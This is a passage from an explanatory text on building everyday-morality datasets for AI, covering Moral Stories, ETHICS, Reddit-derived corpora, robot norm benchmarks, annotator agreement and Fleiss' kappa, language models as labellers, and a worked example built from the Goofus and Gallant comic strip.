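Working from titles made it practical to collect situations at this scale, but a title omits most of the facts. In discussing the situation "wanting to call the cops on my neighbors", Forbes and colleagues note that the call might be worse if the neighbours were African American, because of racial profiling, but the title doesn't include their race. Forbes and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the judgements come from English-speaking North America.

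### Moral Stories: one intention, two actions

Social Chemistry 101 contains norms and judgements but does not pair good actions with bad ones. Emelin and colleagues asked workers to write such pairs based on its norms. Their main difficulty was getting enough variety, so they took norms from the dataset's categories for morality and social norms, dropped the controversial and neutral ones, and gave each worker three to choose from.

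The worker then wrote the other six sentences of the story around the chosen norm. For "You should return things that people drop", the worker might write the story of the wallet and the bus. Fixing the intention first stops the worker from contrasting a decent person with a villain who has different aims.

Workers had to pass a qualification round, and Emelin and colleagues reviewed some of each worker's stories throughout collection. They dismissed workers who ignored corrections. A final check reduced about 14,000 stories to 12,000. Good and bad actions both average 15 words, so a model cannot use length to tell them apart.

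The format still requires writers to find an immoral action for every norm, however mild. In one published story, the norm is to be respectful of others at work, and James wants to eat at his desk in an open-plan office while he finishes a project. The moral action is to fetch a salad, and the immoral one is to fetch a curry from an Indian takeaway, which annoys his colleagues. Many people would see nothing wrong with the curry, and some would find the "immoral" label insulting, yet the paper includes the story as an example. Anyone building a dataset this way should let writers reject a norm that has no believable violation in the situation, and should have people from more than one background read the results.

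### ETHICS: short pairs and long posts

For the everyday part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues combined about 10,000 short scenarios with about 11,000 long ones. Workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote the short scenarios in the first person, using one or two sentences for each. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something that is not clearly wrong. The instructions discouraged divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

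The two texts had to be close in wording, which Hendrycks and colleagues measured by Damerau-Levenshtein distance. This is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions, or swaps of two neighbouring characters, needed to turn one text into the other. Turning "her" into "him" takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2. The texts then went through the relabelling already described, in which four of five workers had to agree.

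The long scenarios run from one to six paragraphs and come from a Reddit forum, evidently AITA, whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. For each comment with a clear verdict, Hendrycks and colleagues added the comment's upvotes to that verdict's total. They kept posts with at least 100 votes if at least 95% of the votes agreed, and they removed highly sexual or political posts. They also kept edited posts out of the test sets, since an edit such as "OK, I've apologised to her" can reveal the verdict.

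These filters make the labels reliable but skew the sample. A post that draws 95% agreement describes either an obvious offence or someone who clearly did nothing wrong and wanted reassurance. The filters remove most real disagreements between flatmates, which fall somewhere in between.

### What a pair prevents

People who write about bad behaviour tend to use angry words, and a model can learn the words instead of the behaviour. The table shows two ways of writing the wallet case.

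| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Written separately | He picked up the wallet and kindly returned it to the lady. | He snatched the poor woman's wallet and sneaked away. |
| Written as a pair | He snatched up the wallet she had dropped and gave it to her. | He snatched up the wallet she had dropped and gave it to his brother. |

Suppose "snatched" occurs in 20 bad actions and 2 good ones in a set of separately written records. A model that answers "unacceptable" whenever the word appears is right in 20 of those 22 records, or 91%, without using the rest of the text. But it would give the same answer for a man who snatched a wallet out of the path of a bus and handed it back to its owner. In the paired records, "snatched" occurs once under each label, so the word alone doesn't predict the label. The model has to use the detail that differs between the two records, which is who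 ends up with the wallet.

Even in a paired dataset, if "his brother" appears only in bad actions, the model can learn to rely on that phrase instead of judging the action. To correct this, the builder can add a pair in which the brother dropped the wallet, so that giving it to him is right. The builder should count how often each common word appears under each label across the whole dataset, because no single pair will show the imbalance.

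Emelin and colleagues tested how much such words helped a model tell good actions from bad ones. They found the 100 words most strongly associated with either kind of action and built a test set from stories whose actions contained none of them. A model that saw only the action scored 79% on this set, compared with the 84% reported earlier for unfamiliar norms. The words had therefore helped by about five points, even though the writers had been told to avoid morally charged language. On a second set, made up of stories whose two actions were most alike in wording, the model scored 80%. When it also had the norm, situation and intention, it scored 92% and 90% on the two sets, so the words mattered less once the model had this context.

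Pairs did not make the ETHICS models robust either. Hendrycks and colleagues gave one of them a scenario in which the narrator advises a woman called Lauren to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model assigned a 55% probability to clear wrongdoing. When they changed the name to Ruth, the probability fell to 46%, which reversed the verdict. A dataset builder could add pairs in which only the name changes and the label stays the same, to teach a model which details should not affect its judgement.

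Writing pairs takes more work than writing single records, and it suits only short texts. The long forum posts in ETHICS are unpaired because they recount people's own experiences, and no matching account exists with one detail changed. Published material occasionally contains ready-made pairs, as in the children's strip *Goofus and Gallant*.

### What forums leave out

Forum posts contain real complications, but people post about some parts of life far more than others. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) examined this for AITA in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*. The team, at the Australian National University, downloaded 148,691 posts made between June 2013 and April 2020. They kept those with a correctly formatted title, at least 50 words, at least ten comments and a verdict, which left 108,307 threads with almost nine million comments.

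Commenters on AITA choose one of five tags: the poster is in the wrong, the poster is not, everyone is, nobody is, or the post needs more information. Users vote on the comments, and after 18 hours the tag of the highest-scoring comment becomes the community's verdict.

Nguyen and colleagues grouped the posts by topic with a statistical method based on which words tend to occur together. This produced 70 clusters, which people then checked, merged and named, leaving 47 topics that covered 94% of the posts. The most common topics were communication and relationships. Most posts combined at least two topics, and these combinations could be very specific. For example, a post by someone who called a friend fat after the friend called her a twig falls under food and friends.

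The forum's rules require posts to describe a recent, non-violent conflict in which the poster took part. This excludes situations that went smoothly, and people rarely ask strangers whether they were wrong to return a wallet, hold a door or comfort a crying colleague. A dataset drawn from AITA will therefore contain many disputes about weddings, in-laws and shared fridges but few everyday kindnesses, even though such kindnesses make up much of what a well-raised child learns.

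Posters also tell their own side of the story. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which posters who described themselves in the passive voice were more often found not at fault. A model trained on such posts may learn to treat the passive voice as a sign of innocence. Most verdicts favour the poster, with "not the asshole" accounting for 65% of posts in 2018 and 55% in 2019.

The forum is still a good source of examples of everyday manners, which machine ethics has studied less than trolley problems. Nicholas Carroll, a philosopher on the team, told ANU that the posts mostly concern what philosophers would call conventional norms, such as letting passengers off a busy train before boarding.

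The skew extends beyond the forum posts to other datasets. About 60% of the situations in Social Chemistry 101 come from the two Reddit forums. Its norms became the prompts for Moral Stories, where Emelin and colleagues also found mostly personal relationships, at home, in shops and at school. ETHICS contains long posts of the same kind. The three datasets are therefore not independent tests of a model. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) still relies on the ANU topics to choose situations for an experiment.

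### Everyday norms in images, video and robots

Language models now write many of the scenarios that crowd workers once wrote. A language model wrote the everyday dilemmas in DailyDilemmas, for example. The more elaborate recent projects concern robots. Forums and crowd workers cannot supply enough material for these projects, because few photographs show places such as shops from a robot's point of view.

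Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ*, give an unusually full account of one such project. They wanted to test whether a robot would respect people's expectations without being told to. A robot that fetches a glass of water has done its task, but it has behaved badly if the glass belongs to someone else. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They divided the places where robots might work into 10 categories and 56 subcategories. A language model wrote scenarios for each, with a title, a description and a reason why the robot would need social understanding. Another model removed duplicates.
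2. They searched image collections for real photographs that could pass as a robot's view. Only 223 survived the filtering. For the other 1,812 scenarios, a language model expanded the description into detailed instructions and an image generator produced the picture. A further model criticised each picture and proposed corrections, and people discarded the poor ones.
3. They generated several things the robot might plausibly do next in each scene.
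4. At least three annotators marked each action as proper, improper or invalid, and the majority decided. Experts reviewed the actions on which annotators disagreed and could throw them out.
5. They removed actions that anyone could judge without the picture.

This left 3,171 labelled actions, 63.2% of them proper. There are also 3,300 questions about which of four regions or paths marked in a picture are suitable.

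The fifth step serves the same purpose for pictures as pairing does for text. An instruction to shout at a child is improper in almost any room, so it wouldn't test whether a system takes the scene into account. But the dataset's coverage depends heavily on what a language model generates when asked about robots, and the largest category is consumer services such as shops and hotels. The annotators all had strong academic records and knew the research on robots. Shoppers and hotel guests, who would have to put up with the robots, might have judged differently what is improper.

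*RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset by several of the same researchers, took a more systematic approach to coverage. The team listed 816 attributes of a scene, grouped under event, time, place, relationship, human and object. To plan each video, a language model combined five to nine kinds of attribute that could naturally occur together, and a video generator then produced the clip. Sampling from a list makes gaps in coverage visible, unlike collecting whatever people happen to post. The team also added 818 real clips, for a total of more than 2,000 videos.

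To produce tempting wrong answers, they also wrote a caption for each video, changed one or two details in it, and generated actions from both captions. If the video shows a woman dropping her wallet on the pavement, the altered caption might have her throwing it into a bin. "Leave it where it is" suits the altered scene but is wrong for the real one, so a model that misses that detail in the video may choose it. Four annotators then judged the actions for each video. All the annotators were Chinese, so the team chose videos whose characters were Chinese too. This limits how widely the dataset applies, but users can tell whose norms the labels follow.

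Real footage avoids the oddities of generated scenes but needs a lot of filtering. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. For each clip, a model wrote one suitable action and three plausible alternatives, each with a justification. Other models removed questions that made no sense or that a system could answer without the video, and two people checked the rest. This process rejected 58.3% of the samples and left 1,853 questions, so building a dataset of this size would take about 4,400 initial samples. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. The best action is to move to dry ground first and help from there, which reconciles helping with staying safe.

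In all these tasks, a model chooses among written actions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-action design of Moral Stories to conduct. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, a planning model receives an ordinary goal that it can reach by keeping a norm or by breaking it. For example, a model told only its destination can cross the road at the crossing or walk straight through the traffic. Three planning models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%. They did better when told the rule, so they failed partly because they did not notice that a norm applied. The 550 scenes cover only eleven tasks, such as queuing, turning off taps and washing used dishes, with 50 variations of each.

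### Good and bad, harm and help

A dataset needs both good and bad examples, and they should come from the same source. For *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) collected 2,172 pictures by searching the web for terms such as "burglary", "exam cheating" and "fly-tipping". Every picture shows something bad, so a program that always answers "immoral" would get full marks, and they had to test their system on innocent scenes from other picture collections. They had trained it on sentences from ETHICS. Training it on the bad pictures and good ones from elsewhere would have risked teaching it to tell the sources apart, for example by separating news photographs from holiday snaps, instead of recognising immorality.

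Moral Stories has one good and one bad action per story, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded forum posts at random until the labels balanced. An even split is convenient for training and scoring, but good and bad actions are not equally common in everyday life. If an AI judge is right about 90% of both good and bad actions, and 10 in every 1,000 actions are bad, it will flag 9 of the 10 bad actions and 99 of the 990 good ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged actions, about 8%, will actually be bad. Anyone building such a judge for use outside the laboratory should keep a second test set with realistic proportions.

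Balanced labels can also hide how little a dataset covers helping. The everyday part of ETHICS divides actions into "clearly wrong" and "not clearly wrong". Returning a wallet and eating a sandwich both belong in the second group, so a model could score perfectly without having learned anything about prosocial actions. The section of ETHICS on virtues does include some prosocial actions. In one example, a man holds a lift door for someone running towards it, and the model has to identify which character trait this shows.

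Moral Stories has many norms about helping, but with only two labels, its writers have to treat a failure to help as immoral. In one story, Stacy has food left over from a party. Giving it to a soup kitchen is labelled moral and throwing it away is labelled immoral. In another, a police interrogator has a suspect waterboarded, which is also labelled immoral. Bernard Gert's distinction between moral rules and moral ideals would separate the two cases, since the rules forbid torture but the ideals only encourage giving food away.

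Social Chemistry 101 can distinguish good actions that people expect from those that are optional, because annotators rate goodness and social pressure separately. Returning a dropped wallet would be good and strongly expected, while carrying a stranger's shopping upstairs would be good but optional. A dataset builder who cares about prosocial actions should copy this feature, or at least use three labels: wrong, acceptable, and good but optional. Later projects have also used the rules of thumb; ProsocialDialog, for example, built conversations around such rules.

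Recent datasets for robots show the same divide. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind dataset centred on avoiding harm. One part starts from hospital reports of injuries, which over-represent accidents much as forums over-represent quarrels. Another starts from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model suggests an addition that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator inserts it, and the model then writes good, bad and neutral instructions for the new scene.

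This picture-editing method produced about 290,000 instructions. ASIMOV has more than 2.9 million in total, most of them text-only and based on the injury reports. People labelled only 1,140 items, all in the test portion. Sermanet and colleagues noticed that many of the generated instructions could be judged without looking at the picture, so they made a small set by hand, with pairs such as "Place paper under this" and "Place finger under this", where the answer depends on the object shown.

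*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), by contrast, covers only prosocial service by robots and leaves out violent, discriminatory and otherwise harmful content. A system would need both kinds of data, because examples of helping give it no practice in refusing, and a system that has learned only to avoid harm may walk past the wallet.

Helping also depends on timing. In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 357 first-person clips from web videos and wrote 8,000 questions about them. Human experts marked the earliest moment in each clip when another person's intention becomes clear. Before then, the correct answer to a question about the intention is "insufficient evidence", and the right response for a robot may be to keep watching or to leave the person alone. A woman who puts her wallet down on a café table and stands up may be leaving it behind or only reaching for her coat. Groups of models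 that Zhou and colleagues tested guessed a specific intention too early in 26% to 51% of such questions.

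## Labelling the actions and handling disagreement

After collecting situations and actions, a dataset's builders need a moral judgement on each action. They must decide who will judge the actions, what to ask these judges, how many of them will judge each action and what to do when they disagree. Users of the finished dataset can easily overlook these decisions because most records show a single label and nothing about where it came from.

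### Who labels and what to ask them

Most dataset builders hire labellers through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Others count votes that forum users have already cast, train their own small team, or use a language model. A few sources come with labels. In *Goofus and Gallant*, for example, the label depends on which of the two boys acts.

The quickest way to label an action is to ask annotators whether it is acceptable. But an annotator who thinks it slightly selfish to walk past a dropped wallet must then either approve of it or give it the same label as keeping the wallet. A scale lets annotators record such differences. Forbes and colleagues had workers rate actions from −2 to 2 and estimate, from 0 to 4, how many people would share the judgement. The builder can use this estimate as a hint of disagreement even with a single annotator, though it is only that person's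 guess about everybody else. Annotators may also use the scale differently, with one choosing −1 and another −2 for an action they think equally bad.

Comparing actions avoids that difficulty. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) randomly paired short descriptions of actions from Reddit posts and asked five workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The resulting 10,000 pairs show which action the workers considered worse, but not whether they considered either unacceptable.

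Annotators can also give reasons. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) asked annotators which of two actions they would choose in a dilemma, why, and what would follow from that choice. The annotators then rated from 1 to 5 how well their choice fitted each of four kinds of ethical principle. Kumar and Jurgens illustrate the four with a lost wallet. Someone who follows rules hands it to the police, someone who wants to do the most good gives the money to charity, someone who respects rights returns it to the owner, and a person of good character returns it and checks whether anything else is missing.

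Written reasons help a builder spot annotators who misread the situation and see when two people reached the same verdict for different reasons. But reasons take time to give, so each annotator handled seven scenarios in the full version of this study and 30 in a short version that asked only for the choice of action. Both versions asked what people *would* do, not what is right, and the children dividing stickers showed that the two can differ.

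### How many people judge each action

Datasets commonly use three annotators per action, which is enough for easy cases. But suppose 60% of a population finds it acceptable to walk past the wallet and 40% does not. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will say "unacceptable" about 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is chosen. In 28% of draws, all three will agree, one way or the other, and the action will look uncontroversial.

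Ratings on a scale have the same problem. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of 555 everyday scenarios, such as crying on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, so its average had a typical standard error of 0.32 points. With only three raters and the same spread of opinion, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. That is precise enough to separate returning a wallet from keeping it, but too rough for many finer distinctions.

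A dataset builder with a limited budget can start with three annotators per action and add more when those three disagree. This method will still miss some disputed actions because the first three annotators happened to agree.

### Fleiss' kappa

Dataset builders usually report how well their annotators agreed. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because annotators would sometimes agree even if they answered at random. Two annotators who each pick "acceptable" at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of the actions.

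Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose three annotators judge four things a passer-by might do after seeing the wallet fall:

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
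| Hands it back | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Gives it to a police officer nearby | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Keeps it | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Walks on without a word | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Observed agreement is the average share of agreeing pairs, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4, or 0.83. Chance agreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the overall mix would match. Seven of the 12 votes are "acceptable" and five are "unacceptable", so chance agreement is (7/12)² + (5/12)², or 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.66 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

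Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels divide. If annotators vote 3–0 for "acceptable" on three actions and 2–1 on a fourth, observed agreement is again 0.83. But 11 of the 12 votes are now "acceptable", so chance agreement rises to 0.85 and kappa falls to −0.09, which is worse than chance, even though only one vote dissented. A collection made up mainly of good behaviour, which Watson wanted for EthicsNet, would therefore tend to get low kappas even if its annotators rarely disagreed. Kappas are comparable only between datasets with a similar balance of labels, which others can check if the builder publishes the raw votes.

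### What a low value can mean

A careless worker who clicks at random will disagree with the others on easy actions as well as hard ones, and can usually be identified by planting a few questions with obvious answers. Lourie and colleagues screened their workers with software that estimates each person's reliability from how often they agree with the rest. This finds random clickers, but it may also give a low score to a careful worker whose upbringing differs from everyone else's. Dataset builders should check how a worker did on the obvious questions before excluding them.

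Careful annotators also disagree when a question is vague. One may picture the wallet's owner within earshot and another may picture her on a departing bus, or one may answer "Would I mind?" while another answers "Is it wrong?" Detailed guidelines reduce such differences, as they did in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. It also helps to let annotators report problems with an item. Forbes and colleagues allowed workers to mark a rule of thumb as confusing, vague or poor instead of judging it, and the workers did so for 2% of the rules.

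If careful annotators still differ when the facts and the question are clear, they probably disagree about morality. Walking past the wallet is a likely example. Some people think nobody has to help a stranger, and others think calling out takes so little effort that staying silent is inexcusable. A guideline would raise kappa here too, but only by replacing the annotators' opinions with the dataset builder's.

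### Dropping disputed actions, taking the majority or keeping the votes

Builders have three main ways to treat the fourth action in the example:

| Treatment | What the dataset holds for "walks on without a word" |
|---|---|
| Drop disputed actions | Nothing |
| Take the majority | "Unacceptable" |
| Keep the votes | One "acceptable", two "unacceptable" |

Dropping the disputed action leaves three unanimous records and a kappa of exactly 1. The dataset looks more reliable, but it no longer includes the one action that people argue about, so a model can't learn from it. ETHICS filters its data this way, using a four-in-five rule for short scenarios and a 95% rule for forum posts. Such filters also remove garbled and ambiguous records, which is a good reason to use them in a collection of plain manners. However, an action on which the population divides evenly would still pass a four-in-five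 rule 37.5% of the time and be labelled as if people agreed on it. A builder who drops actions should report how many, and preferably publish them in a separate file.

Taking the majority label keeps the action but discards the evidence that annotators disagreed about it. "Walks on without a word" gets the same label as "keeps it", and training pushes the model towards certainty about both. Either treatment therefore removes the information about which cases were hard before training begins. The test set usually goes through the same process, so a model can score well on it despite this loss.

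A majority of annotators can also be wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, for which they trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics must sometimes correct a theory to fit common moral opinion and sometimes reject a common opinion because it is unjust. Pooled labels supply only the common opinion. A builder who accepts Rawls's view therefore needs a procedure for overruling the annotators, and should record where it was used so that nobody mistakes the result for a survey.

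If two-thirds of annotators label an action unacceptable, training on the majority label pushes the model's probability of "unacceptable" towards 1. Training on the full distribution of votes moves it towards 0.67 instead, so the model also learns that people disagree about the action.

The main part of Scruples holds 32,766 accounts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum and records how 626,714 votes on them were divided among the forum's five verdicts on who was in the wrong. In one account, the poster told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before the salesperson could speak. A friend called this rude, but all seven voters found the salesperson in the wrong.

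A distribution can still be ambiguous. A model that gives a 50% probability that the poster is at fault may be predicting an evenly split vote, or it may be unable to predict the vote at all. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their models to produce a range of possible vote shares instead of one. The width of the range shows how uncertain the prediction is, so a narrow range around 50% means that the model predicts a nearly even split.

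Training on vote shares instead of majority labels improved predictions only slightly. Lourie and colleagues scored predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted shares are closer to the real votes. A RoBERTa model scored 1.043 when trained on majority labels and 1.027 when trained on vote shares. Treating all five verdicts as equally likely would score 1.609, and they estimated the best possible score at 0.735. The benefit disappeared when they counted each vote as a separate example, which let posts with thousands of votes dominate. These were 2020 models reading long, messy stories, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The stronger reason to keep the votes is that researchers can compute majority labels from them later but can't recover the votes from the labels.

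Vote shares are also unreliable when there are few votes. The median post in Scruples has eight, and an even split among eight votes has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Forum users can read one another's verdicts before giving their own, so their votes are less independent than those of separately hired annotators. Lourie and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only comments that replied directly to the post.

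### Whose norms the labels record

A vote share reflects the views of the people who voted. Forbes and colleagues found some differences in judgement between people with different characteristics, even among the North American workers who worked on Social Chemistry 101. Scruples records the views of people who comment on one Reddit forum, and the data do not include their countries or ages. Lourie and colleagues warn users that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

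Kumar and Jurgens's UniMoral dataset covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three speakers of each language judged each scenario, and all annotators completed questionnaires on their moral and cultural values. In every language, people rated good character highly as a reason for their choices. Arabic and Hindi speakers also put much weight on rights, Spanish speakers on the general good and Russian speakers on duty.

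Each language probably had only about 110 annotators, based on the number of judgements and the size of each person's batch. All were recruited through Prolific. Language is also a rough proxy for culture, since a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid or Lima.

A language model produced UniMoral's scenarios in English, writing some in imitation of psychologists' dilemmas and rephrasing others from Reddit. A translation program then converted them into the other languages, and people checked the results. Only the judgements are native to each language, although *One Model, Many Morals*, a 2025 study of whether models' verdicts change with the language of the question, describes the scenarios as native too. The dataset can therefore show how Hindi speakers judge dilemmas that first appeared in English, but not which dilemmas they would have raised themselves.

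A much larger survey measures how much judgements of everyday behaviour differ between societies. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating and kissing, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. They used a six-step scale, coded from −2.5 to 2.5. The combinations ranked in much the same order everywhere, and the researchers call the differences between societies "relatively small".

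The differences follow a pattern, however. Societies where people favour care and liberty when these conflict with loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall and more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Ethiopia and Sweden differed most in this preference, and the fitted model implies a gap of about 0.9 points between their average ratings, on a scale five points wide. A gap of that size could easily move a borderline action from good to bad or the reverse, but it would not turn a clearly good action into a clearly bad one.

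Verdicts also change over time. For 22 societies, Eriksson and colleagues had comparable ratings from about twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, by 0.56 points on average, while flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34. Datasets should therefore record when each label was collected as well as where.

The survey probably understates some differences. Over half of the participants were students, and their average age was 27. To satisfy local ethics review, the Kuwaiti version left out kissing and flirting and the Saudi version left out kissing, and those societies might well have differed from the others on these behaviours. The list also covers only public manners, so agreement on acts such as returning a wallet or owning up to a breakage could be higher or lower.

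### Language models as annotators

A language model can label thousands of actions in an afternoon at little cost. For each scenario, Strimling and colleagues needed about 40 people but only five queries to each model. They asked the models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. GPT-4.5's estimates came closer to the real averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. When the models had to answer in whole numbers, as the participants did, GPT-4.5 did better than 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 98.7%, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

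The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the models predicted an average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant with unusual views about kissing in cinemas scored badly without having made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues argue that people judging what is appropriate are largely estimating the shared norm, which makes the comparison fairer than it seems. They still suggest repeating the study with people also predicting the average. Whether or not the comparison was fair, the result is encouraging for a builder who wants majority labels for American manners.

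The remaining errors matter because the models tend to share them. American participants rated reading in church about 6.4 out of 9, presumably with hymns and scripture in mind, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4. All the models rated mumbling at the movies too low, although it is the considerate way to talk there. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. If three models are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 18%, compared with 42% for three independent annotators.

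A model asked the same question five times will usually give similar answers, so a builder who treats them as the work of five annotators will get a high kappa that measures only repetition. Some of this consistency comes from the model's tendency to repeat certain numbers, which has nothing to do with manners. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, such as 2.35 and 7.85.

Outside the United States the models do much worse. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in each of the 90 societies. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did (ratios of 0.43 to 0.49). The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with correlations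 between estimates and survey ratings across societies averaging only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more about them, than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

Asking in the local language helped a little. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The real American ratings were not especially close to these answers, ranking between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. A builder who asks a model whether an action is acceptable without naming a society may therefore get labels that reflect the model's estimates of American views but are not marked as American in the data.

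Models used as annotators can also be withdrawn. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, so nobody can use it to reproduce or extend those labels. Dataset builders should at least store the model's exact version, the prompt and every answer, and have people from the intended population label a random sample for comparison. That sample matters most when related models produce the labels, are trained on them and are tested against them, because a shared error, such as labelling reading in church as rude, would then be scored as correct.

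## A worked example: a dataset made from a children's comic strip

The Goofus and Gallant Story Corpus is small enough to follow from its source to its test scores. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, built it from a comic strip in *Highlights*, an American children's magazine. The strip shows two boys in everyday situations, with Goofus behaving badly and Gallant behaving well. When guests arrive, for example, Goofus turns the television on and Gallant turns it off.

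### A source that comes with its labels

Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so nobody has to judge the panels one by one. Al Nahian and colleagues labelled everything Gallant does "normative", meaning in line with society's norms, and everything Goofus does "non-normative". These labels correspond to "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

The strip also contrasts good and bad conduct in similar situations, whereas Moral Stories had to pay writers to produce such contrasts. It never shows what either boy's behaviour leads to, so it lacks the happy and unhappy endings that revealed the answers in that dataset.

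Al Nahian and colleagues prefer such material to scraped forum posts because the posts carry the biases of the community they come from. They have a similar complaint about crowdsourced stories, whose writers are usually not experts. The comic's makers designed each strip to teach children a particular lesson, and the researchers hope this clarity partly makes up for the small number of examples. *Highlights* also gave permission to release the material.

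This argument is good on noise but weaker on bias, because a single publisher also has a point of view. Strips from the 1950s showed Goofus crying in pain while Gallant held back his tears. Since 2000, Gallant has expressed his feelings more openly. Julie Beck, who read decades of strips for an *Atlantic* article that Bunk excerpts, called the panels "remarkable windows into history". Al Nahian and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017, partly to keep the norms recent.

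Two earlier papers on the strip suggest that its verdicts are not always obvious from the panels. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) reports that people matched the strip's verdict 82% of the time. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues had crowd workers judge panels without knowing which boy they were looking at. The team discarded panels on which the workers did not confirm the strip's verdict, which reduced 900 annotations to 772 comics. So for roughly one panel in seven, readers seem to need the boy's name to know the strip's verdict.

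### From panels to records

The 2025 corpus contains 1,387 short texts from the panels but only 819 pictures, all from 2001 or later, because the older pictures were of poorer quality. Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the boys' names with pronouns such as "he", because a model could otherwise learn that "Goofus" means "unacceptable" and ignore the rest of the sentence.

They also wanted each record to name the principle the boy follows or violates, such as "be responsible". They started from a list of 54 human values compiled by Kiesel and colleagues, and ran those researchers' model over the strip's texts. The model predicted 27 of the values, which became the permitted principles. This shortened the list quickly, but it could have dropped values that the model was bad at recognising.

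Next, 150 crowd workers from English-speaking countries labelled 400 of the 819 panels. Each worker chose three principles for each of eight panels. Three workers labelled each panel, and the principle they chose most often became its label. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54.

Al Nahian and colleagues found that people understood the principles differently and that one action could fit several of them. For example, when Gallant studies before watching television, he is being both responsible and compliant. Two workers may therefore choose different principles even though they agree about how he behaved.

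The 2022 team had the same difficulty. They showed people a written description of a comic and asked which of 13 principles it illustrated. People's first choice matched the dataset's label only about 14% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The test used one comic per principle, so the exact figure means little, but it is hard to call a label correct if so few readers would choose it.

A builder could respond by keeping all the workers' choices. Al Nahian and colleagues instead looked for a more consistent annotator and switched to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The new procedure had four steps:

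1. A crowd worker described each picture in simple sentences, and a second worker added anything missing. They could write that a boy was frowning, but not that he was sad.
2. GPT-4o received this description, the text of the action, the 27 principles with definitions, and a statement of whether the action followed or violated social norms. It named the two principles that fitted best and explained each choice. It could also propose a new one.
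3. The team repeated the query five times for every panel and kept the most frequent answers as Principle 1 and Principle 2.
4. People reviewed a sample of the results.

The prompt included the strip's verdict, so GPT-4o never had to decide whether an action was good. It only had to justify the verdict, and it would presumably have found a principle for a mistaken one too. The five queries are also not five independent opinions. The sample explanations in *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (Harrison, 2024), a set of slides by one of the corpus's makers, mention Goofus and Gallant by name, so either the prompts still contained the names or the model recognised the strip.

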